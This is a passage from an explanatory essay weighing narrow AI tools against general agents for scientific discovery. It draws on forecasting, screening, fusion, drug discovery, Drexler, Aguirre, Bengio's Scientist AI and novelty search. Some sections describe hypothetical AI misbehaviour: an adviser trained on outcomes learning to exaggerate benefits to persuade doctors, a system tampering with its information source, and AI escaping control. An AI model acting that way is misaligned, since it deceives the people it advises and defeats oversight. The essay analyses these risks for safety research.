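where the second mean covers all pairs of members, and lower is better. In the example, an ensemble in which half the members give a town 20 mm and half give it none scores 10 − 5 = 5. An ensemble in which every member gives it 10 mm scores 10. The honest spread now wins. More training on the old objective would not have fixed the smoothing, so people had to notice the problem and choose a better score. Google DeepMind adopted the same approach for its next model, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares with GenCast.

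According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its AI model, AIFS, has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. But *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that the physics-based ensemble still predicts wind near the ground better. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early warning of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and the AI ensemble predicted less than the physics-based one. AIFS also works on a coarser grid, and ECMWF still calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physics-based system helps to produce.

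### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes are a harder test, because people rely partly on the forecast to decide whether to evacuate. Every year, the US National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts against its best reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of individual models for the same storms and times. It counts only what was available to forecasters when they had to decide.

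| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | US physics-based global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead (nautical miles) | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead (nautical miles) | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days ahead (nautical miles) | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead (nautical miles) | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |
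| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days ahead (knots) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days ahead (knots) | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.1 |

The DeepMind model's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 18% lower than that of the official forecast. The small difference at five days is weak evidence because it comes from only 59 forecasts, many for the same few storms. For wind speed, the model was about as accurate as the forecasters in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters also did better than the available models on storms that strengthened very quickly, but that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and the center only began using AI models in June 2025.

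DeepMind's model beat these forecasters even though they could see its output while they worked. Part of the reason, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), is that the center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts swung much more than the official ones. The evidence on steadiness is mixed, though, as ECMWF reports that machine-learned forecasts are generally less jumpy than physics-based ones.

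The official verification for 2026 is not due until spring 2027. Local 10 reports unofficial figures through September 6 from a former branch chief at the center. By those figures, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the Pacific. Its wind-speed forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and an aid that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both. The Atlantic adds little to the sample because its season had ten named storms and only one hurricane, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026).

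Conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the official forecasts closely followed DeepMind's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. A year earlier, forecasters had relied largely on a DeepMind model when they predicted that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would strengthen rapidly to Category 5. Melissa struck Jamaica almost three days later.

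The track forecasts can fairly be called superhuman at most lead times, but the wind speed forecasts cannot yet. People still issue the forecast, and they blend several models to do it. They also use data from aircraft and satellites to judge a storm's current structure, which an algorithm does not do, according to a center official quoted in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Narrow models do not all deserve the same trust, and one that predicts a storm's track well may predict its strength poorly. ECMWF's AI model also beat the official track forecasts in 2025, but it had basically no skill at predicting hurricane strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). ECMWF introduced a partial correction in August 2026.

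### Avoiding collisions between aircraft

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older version, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specify what they want to avoid and a computer works out the best advice for each situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

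A situation *s* includes the height difference between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they are closest, and the advice already in force. Each possible piece of advice *a* has an expected total cost:

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min *J*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and the minimum is over the advice *a*′ that could follow. A near-collision has a very high cost, an alert has a small one, and reversing earlier advice has a somewhat larger one than an alert. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft are closest and works backward. For example, if a near-collision had a cost of 1 and an alert had a cost of 0.01, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than one percentage point.

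Engineers do all this before flight and store the results in a table. In the air, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the advice with the lowest cost. It learns nothing during the flight and cannot change its costs, so engineers can examine the whole table in advance. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues did part of this examination in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They proved mathematically under what conditions advice is safe, then checked an early version of ACAS X and found some situations in which its advice did not meet those conditions. The system's fixed objective had not prevented these errors, but they could be found before anyone flew with the table because its contents did not change.

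Near-collisions are too rare for a randomized trial, so the evidence comes mainly from simulated encounters based on radar recordings. It compares the table with TCAS rather than with unaided pilots, and "superhuman" fits only loosely because nobody performs the table's task by hand. The pilot normally flies the maneuver, but human judgment does not always add safety. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, and 71 people died in the collision. Pilots are now instructed to put the system's advice ahead of a controller's.

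### Breast cancer screening

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make some second readings unnecessary. The AI's objective was to separate mammograms that show cancer from those that do not. According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

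*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to find in time. Doctors diagnose them after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due.

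The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI met the researchers' preset criterion, which was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without it. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, which is more than the trial can support.

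The evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared with AI. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. The next screening might have caught many of them, and some might never have caused harm. In an earlier analysis of the trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, screening with AI found 53 more invasive cancers and 23 more of the early, contained kind that is more likely to be harmless. Overdiagnosis may therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

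ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier finding from the same trial that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters wherever there are too few radiologists. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and never let the AI read alone, so it does not show that the AI is superhuman. Radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests, but the AI made one important decision, because only one radiologist read the mammograms it gave a low score.

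### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. The plasma can become unstable in thousandths of a second, too fast for people to control it by hand. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control it in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Physicists specified the plasma current, position and shape they wanted, and the network was trained in a simulator using a score for how closely the plasma matched those targets. The researchers then connected the network, without further training, to a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held several plasma shapes and, briefly, two separate plasmas at once.

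In this case the AI took every action itself, and people only chose the target and could end the experiment. Seo, Kim and colleagues gave a network a more safety-related task in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024). On the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, the network kept the plasma's pressure high while holding down the predicted risk of a disruptive instability. The relevant comparison is with the conventional automatic controllers that tokamaks already use, because people react too slowly to do the work of either. Both results are demonstrations on research machines. They show that a narrow system can do the job, but are little evidence yet of its reliability over years in a power plant.

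### What AlphaFold changed downstream

AlphaFold's predictions are valuable only if they change what scientists do next. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold could plausibly have caused the increase, since a prediction helps crystallographers interpret their data. But the finding is weak evidence of cause and effect, because researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold, and the most productive or best-funded laboratories may have been the first to adopt it.

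Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold's use in drug discovery more directly in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*. For two proteins that matter in drug research, they had a computer search large libraries for molecules that might bind, once using AlphaFold's structure and once using the experimental one. They then made and tested hundreds of the suggested molecules, and similar shares from the two searches bound. For these proteins, a predicted structure was about as useful as an experimental one at this early step. The study did not cover the later steps that determine whether any such molecule becomes a medicine.

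*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reports clinical results for medicines designed with other AI systems. Of 24 that had finished phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten is a small number, but one would expect this pattern if AI were better at designing molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

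Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a partial counterexample, because software from Insilico Medicine helped to pick the target as well as the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, in which lung capacity rose by an average of 98 ml over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. That is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The psoriasis drug zasocitinib has gone further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had met its main goals in phase 3, the large trials that precede approval. Chemists designed it with software that calculates how tightly a molecule binds, but the drug's target was already well known.

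### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of a process and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that finding a protein's structure takes one year of a ten-year drug program, so *p* is 0.1. Making that step ten times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1.10. Making it instantaneous raises the factor to 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, which is the limit however accurate structure prediction becomes, and the program still takes nine years. Halving the program would require removing five years of work, and much of the time goes into trials in which doctors must wait to see what happens to patients.

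Rentosertib shows the same problem. Insilico needed only about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate molecule, but it chose that molecule in early 2021 and the phase 2a results didn't appear until June 2025. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, makes a similar point with the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80%, so the bomb would have cost almost as much even if the physicists' work had been free.

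The law assumes that the other steps stay the same and that every program succeeds, but most drug candidates fail. If one in ten works, a company must run an average of ten programs per new medicine. If a better choice of target raises this to one in five, it needs only five, which halves the cost of each success even though no trial gets shorter. The law also does not apply when a structure makes possible a project that nobody could have started without it, since there is no earlier duration to compare with. AlphaFold's largest effect on medicine may come from raising success rates and making new projects possible. Both depend on what people decide to investigate, and accuracy scores for protein structures do not measure either.

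### What "most of the value" can mean

Amdahl's law also helps explain why narrow systems have done so well in forecasting, detection and control. In these jobs, the step that the AI improves is a large part of what limits the result. A more accurate three-day hurricane forecast is useful as soon as it arrives, and it can be checked against the storm within days. The other things these jobs require, such as satellites, radiologists and evacuation plans, already exist. The claim about "most of the value" is strong if it means most of the measured benefit from AI in these jobs so far. These studies show that an open-ended system is not needed to reach this level of performance, but they don't show that one would do worse, because none of them included one.

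The phrase can also mean the largest share of the benefit that AI could eventually bring. Preventing a disease might be worth more than many years of better screening for it, and the mammography evidence does not show which kind of system would find a way to prevent it. For inventing treatments or technologies, a defender of narrow systems has to argue separately that each step holding back progress can have a fixed objective, or that people can do the remaining steps well enough. Zasocitinib fits that argument fairly well, because scientists already knew the target and the software had a clear quantity to calculate. The argument is much harder to make for a disease for which nobody knows the right target.

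## The case that narrow tools and human scientists are enough

Some people think that narrow systems will be enough even for inventing treatments and technologies, because human scientists can do whatever the systems cannot. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most valuable problems can be divided into parts that each have a well-specified measure of success.
2. People can choose the questions and combine the answers.
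3. Progress will be slower than with general, autonomous AI, but the delay is tolerable.
4. Doing without such AI makes everyone much safer.

No author states the argument in exactly this form. Anthony Aguirre, who uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that leave people in control, defends a version of each of the four premises. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues mainly that problems can be divided. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has worked out how research might proceed without agents.

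If valuable problems can be divided so that narrow tools handle some parts and people can do the rest, then every valuable result can be reached without an autonomous system. Some results would arrive later, in exchange for safety. The four premises do not establish whether people who choose tools could keep up with rivals who choose agents.

### Many services in place of one agent

Researchers can divide the search for an antibiotic into smaller problems. They look for a protein that the bacterium cannot live without, work out its structure, find a molecule that blocks it, and check that the molecule will not harm the patient. Developers can define numerical scores for structure, binding strength and toxicity, and train a separate system for each. Such systems already work well in weather forecasting and collision avoidance, where people chose the score carefully.

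*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends this idea to nearly everything people might want from AI. Drexler starts from the way people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from the services those systems provide. Earlier studies of superintelligence had usually pictured a single mind pursuing its own goals. In one of his examples, a translation system could become better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate. As developers automate more tasks, including AI research itself, the available services could come to cover almost all the work that people do, which Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services". Some of these services might be agents, but he thinks progress does not depend on them.

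He argues that even high-level design work breaks down into subtasks that do not resemble an agent's work. For a bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate whether each would stand, and a third estimate the cost. An engineer would then choose a design, and none of the services would need a plan for getting the bridge built.

A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A translator who knows something about law and cooking will make fewer mistakes with contracts and recipes, and Drexler sees no reason to keep such knowledge from a machine. He also accepts that open-ended learning can develop skills that developers then apply to bounded tasks, although he thinks human-like learning about the world brings its own risks. His proposal restricts what each system is for much more than how it learns.

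The antibiotic problem is easy to divide into parts because microbiologists have spent decades finding out how antibiotics work. Researchers cannot yet do this for a disease that nobody understands, so they don't know which tools to build.

Drexler answers that one service can develop new services, guided by people's goals and by models that predict what people would approve of. This helps when people know roughly what they want and lack only the software, but less when they have trouble deciding what would be worth having. A service that makes this decision faces the same problem as the laboratory choosing which mechanism of Alzheimer's disease to study. If its developers let it decide anyway, it begins to look more like the catalyst agent than like AlphaFold. Otherwise, the people who use it have to decide what is worth having.

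### What people would still do

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that if nobody built AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit. He points out that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and that many of the best systems for scientific prediction are narrow. He sees no need for an AI to become a nuclear physicist, because human physicists do that work. He would rather give powerful tools to the millions of talented people who already work in science and medicine.

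For larger jobs, Aguirre proposes composite systems, in which several AI components and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can follow. No component would come close to AGI, although the whole might be general and highly capable. He would call such a system controllable only if people make the important decisions themselves and its developers guarantee the limits of what it can do wherever it acts on its own. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it, which engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually supply some of these guarantees. At present they work only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he calls the plan very ambitious.

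Combining the answers takes more skill than it may seem. If a project relies on five tools in a row, each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A scientist can improve on this by checking each result before using it in the next step, but she has to know when to be suspicious. AlphaFold 3 still predicted with high confidence that molecules would bind to proteins whose binding sites had been ruined, and an inexperienced chemist might have believed it.

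People also need honest advice if they are to make the decisions. If an AI adviser that recommends treatments to doctors is rewarded in training whenever patients recover, it may learn to exaggerate the benefits of the treatment it favors, because that makes doctors more likely to choose it. Drexler argues that developers can avoid this by optimizing advice for what would happen if the client took a given action, not for whether the client takes it. Training then doesn't reward the adviser for being persuasive. Karnofsky left this condition unstated when he described tools. Drexler concedes that competition may still favor systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

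Human checking also takes time, and it will account for more of the delay as the tools get faster. Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in every step, so oversight need not slow it down much. That is plausible for software, which a computer can test overnight. He accepts that real-world applications raise different concerns. In a medical experiment, for example, someone still has to examine the patient.

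### A research cycle without an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system with no goals could form theories and decide what to test, the parts of science that seem to most need an agent. They describe agency as having three ingredients: intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world), and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They think an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A narrow system has limited intelligence. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, would be extremely intelligent but would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

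The research cycle starts with the data that scientists already have. The Scientist AI proposes several theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability based on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The system then looks for an experiment that would help decide between the theories. People perform or simulate the experiment, add the result to the data, and begin again.

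Bengio and colleagues would choose experiments by expected information gain, which is how much an experiment can be expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For an experiment *e* with possible outcomes *y*, the standard formula is

IG(*e*) = *H*(*T*) − Σ *P*(*y* | *e*) · *H*(*T* | *y*, *e*)

Here *H*(*T*) = −Σ *P*(*T*) log₂ *P*(*T*) is the current uncertainty about the theories *T*, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *y*, *e*) is the uncertainty that would remain after outcome *y*.

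The chemist whose catalyst stops working after a few days could use this formula. Carbon may be building up on the catalyst's surface, or its metal particles may be clumping together. If the two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. She could heat the catalyst in air, which should burn off any carbon, and see whether it recovers. If recovery has a probability of 90% under the carbon theory and 10% under the clumping theory, either result will leave one theory with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so she gains 0.53 bits from the experiment.

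She could instead run the reaction at a lower temperature and see whether the catalyst lasts longer. If the chance that it does is 60% under the carbon theory and 40% under the clumping theory, 0.97 bits of uncertainty remain after the test, so she gains only 0.03 bits of information. She would need more than 18 runs to learn as much as she would from burning off the carbon once.

A real laboratory has too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the gain from imagined results. The Scientist AI picks an experiment, picks a theory at random, weighted by its probability, and then draws an outcome from that theory's predictions. It divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its probability averaged over all the theories, and takes the logarithm. Under the carbon theory, this gives log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits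 if the imagined catalyst recovers and log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 bits if it does not. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53, the same as before. A second network then learns to propose experiments with a high estimated gain more often.

The formula compares only the theories already on the list. If the real cause is an impurity in the gas supply, which isn't on the list, the chemist may do an excellent experiment and end up 90% sure of something false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no search can guarantee finding the best theory. They suggest at least including every theory that human scientists have already proposed. The formula also doesn't measure importance. Half a bit of information about why paint peels counts as much as half a bit about what causes Alzheimer's disease, so people still have to choose the subject.

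It is also debatable whether the whole cycle is free of goals, because the second network favors experiments with high information gain. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with the source of its information. They would rule out such plans in advance, have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it models, and use the Scientist AI to screen proposed experiments for harm. The people who run the experiments are a further safeguard. If a robot carried out every proposal automatically, it and the Scientist AI would together be an agent, because they would take a sequence of actions toward a goal.

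### What LawZero has built

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the Scientist AI. By late 2026, LawZero had published theoretical papers and some experiments on existing language models, but its research page listed no Scientist AI that anyone else could use.

Its most detailed safety argument appeared in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that their method of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without adopting their aims. Training would also never reward the predictor for what its answers cause to happen in the world. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

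*P*(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*

*R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the possible predictors are grouped by training error. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one would be no more than one in a million.

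The proof is short if we accept that *C* has a limit, and the main question is how large the two numbers are. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small on theoretical grounds, because a dangerous predictor would have to be wrong in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training would push it toward that pattern. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the researchers have proposed experiments to test their assumptions. They have specified what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve, but have not given an algorithm for it.

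The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that someone builds around the predictor. A guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm, and the analysis assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. That assumption is reasonable for a suggested drug molecule but not for a collision warning, and the paper says that such cases need a separate analysis.

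Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 employees in July 2026 and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components of the Scientist AI. Bengio later told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that recent advances in AI had led LawZero to aim for results that could matter sooner. He wants to show that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't almost always produce systems that cheat and hide it. LawZero has not yet shown the full research cycle working on a scientific problem.

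### Without goals is not the same as narrow

Even if LawZero builds a working Scientist AI, that would not show that narrow optimizers are enough, because its designers want it to answer questions about any subject. Bengio and colleagues do write in their 2025 paper that narrow systems "might be sufficient (for now)" for research, since most investigations stay within one field. But for problems that need a more creative generalist, they suggest using a more powerful Scientist AI to train the narrow systems. Scientists would then work with narrow tools, but someone would have to build a general system first.

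The Scientist AI might even be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues' argument about models with fixed training data does not apply to it, because each cycle brings new experimental results. If its theories remained novel to human scientists and learnable by them, the system would meet the definition of open-endedness, even though it had no goals of its own and people ran every experiment. Bengio's proposal is therefore a reason to avoid agents, but not open-ended systems.

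Aguirre and Drexler do not argue for relying only on narrow systems either. Aguirre's Tool AI includes general-purpose systems, and Drexler's services would together cover almost every task. If all three authors are right, science can do without autonomous agents with general abilities. Concluding that narrow systems are enough requires the stronger premise that people can do all the general thinking themselves.

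### Usefulness and danger

Critics of the argument expect general-purpose digital agents, which could do many human jobs, to improve human health far more than AlphaFold will. They point out that medical progress requires whole industries to develop, manufacture and deliver treatments. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. For similar reasons, these critics doubt that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease. They also think the same qualities make agents useful and dangerous, so no one can remove the danger without making them less useful.

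The MRI example is a good reason to doubt that one tool in one field could transform medicine, but it is less convincing as a case for agents. A helium plant takes a long time to build no matter who designs it, and a digital agent would have to wait for the construction crew. An agent could still help with the design, purchasing and permits as well as the medical research. People could use a separate tool for each job, but they would have to coordinate the work themselves.

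Whether an AI system's usefulness and danger have the same source depends on its job. A system that predicts which molecule will bind to a protein is useful because of the knowledge it contains, and giving it goals would not make it more useful. But an agent that runs a factory has to pursue a goal for months and act without asking for approval, which are the properties that Bengio and colleagues worry about. The critics seem right about agents that replace workers, but their claim is much weaker for systems that help scientists understand something.

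Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high capability, generality and autonomy. He thinks systems with only one or two of these properties can provide most of the benefit, although he expects those with two to require major efforts to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone but will not decide to, and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

A tool is still dangerous if someone wants to use it to do harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use the Scientist AI to design biological weapons. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. Drexler also accepts that AI services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. The premise that tools are much safer is therefore more convincing for loss of control than for misuse.

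### Waiting and rushing

Aguirre admits that without AGI people would wait longer for "immortality and the cure to all diseases", and he considers this a real loss. He still favors waiting, because people could build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone would then enjoy the benefits. Rushing could cause a catastrophe that can't be reversed. Bengio makes a similar judgment in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, saying that a cure for cancer would not be worth having if another version of the same AI might go rogue and kill billions of people with biological weapons.

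A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Counting only the lives of people now alive, waiting is worthwhile if

*n* · *d* < Δ*p* · *N*

where *n* is the length of the delay in years, *d* is the number of deaths that faster progress would have prevented each year, Δ*p* is how much the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and *N* is the world's population, about 8 billion. If *d* is 5 million, a ten-year delay costs 50 million lives, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. But about 60 million people die each year. If agents could prevent half of those deaths, the same delay would cost 300 million lives, and it would have to lower the risk by 3.75 points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living.

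Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence above 10%. If those researchers are right, even the higher threshold seems attainable. But the calculation depends on how much waiting would lower the risk, and ten more years might not lower it, even if it is high today.

Waiting is also less reversible than Aguirre suggests, because patients who die before a cure arrives can't benefit if humanity later changes its mind. His claim that almost everyone would still benefit is fair for a five-year wait, but over thirty years, at the present rate, about 1.8 billion people would die. The delay also improves safety only if researchers use the time to learn how to build such systems safely and nobody else builds one first.

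## The case that frontier discovery needs open-ended search

In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. One of them makes an enzyme that survives near-boiling temperatures. Twenty years later, biochemists used that enzyme to turn the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, into a routine method. Laboratories worldwide have since used PCR to test people for COVID-19. An agency that wanted better tests for viruses in 1965 would probably have funded virologists rather than Brock.

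The case for narrow tools and human scientists depends on whether people can divide a valuable problem into parts and recognize progress on each part. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think this approach usually fails for the most ambitious goals. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that great discoveries depend on stepping stones, which are earlier discoveries that made a later one possible but did not look like progress toward it. An objective is deceptive if its score falls, or fails to rise, along the path to the solution. Someone who follows such an objective will pass over the stepping stones.

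Their best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's research group built. Users pick the pictures they like from a set, and the program makes new variations of them. Stanley once picked a picture that looked like an alien's face. After more rounds of choosing, the eyes had moved down and become the wheels of a car. If he had been trying to breed a car, he would have had no reason to keep the face. Woolley (2012), a doctoral student of Stanley's, tested the problem experimentally and concluded that a search aimed at a particular picture may miss it even though it can be found.

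### A maze with misleading dead ends

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. An evolutionary algorithm ran the robot with each network for a fixed time, scored the result, and bred new networks from the highest-scoring ones.

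Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring and kept everything else the same. The usual way rewards a robot for ending near the goal:

*f* = *b* − *d*

Here *d* is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal, and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. Suppose a dead end stops 2 units short of the goal, while the real route first leads to a corner 15 units from the goal. If *b* is 20, a robot stuck in the dead end scores 18 and a robot that has reached the corner scores 5, so the algorithm discards the robot that was on the real route.

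The alternative, called novelty search, rewards a robot for ending where few others have ended. Its score is the average squared distance to the *k* nearest final positions of other robots:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²

The algorithm compares each robot with the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. If *k* is 3 and a robot in the crowded dead end has neighbors 1, 1 and 2 units away, its novelty is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. A robot alone in the far corner, with neighbors 6, 7 and 9 units away, scores (36 + 49 + 81) / 3 ≈ 55. The algorithm breeds from that robot, and once the corner has filled up, the highest scores go to robots that get beyond it.

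As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

Rewarding novelty and rewarding closeness to the goal both always solved the medium maze, but rewarding novelty took about 18,000 trials on average and rewarding closeness about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than chance.

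Novelty search also worked better than rewarding distance when a simulated two-legged robot had to learn to walk. Rewarding distance favors robots that fall as far forward as possible, which does not lead to walking. Novelty search stops rewarding falls once the robots have found a few ways to fall. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.04 meters in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.88 meters for robots rewarded for distance. The best robots covered 13.7 and 6.8 meters, respectively.

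Lehman and Stanley could have avoided the deception by measuring distance along the corridors instead of closeness to the goal, because every step on the right route would then have raised the score. That score requires a map of the maze, which a person can draw in a minute. Nobody knows the steps that lead to a treatment for a disease that nobody understands, so nobody can write the equivalent score. The developers of ECMWF's weather model could use each day's weather to find and fix what was wrong with their score, but a researcher who is thirty years away from a cure gets no such correction.

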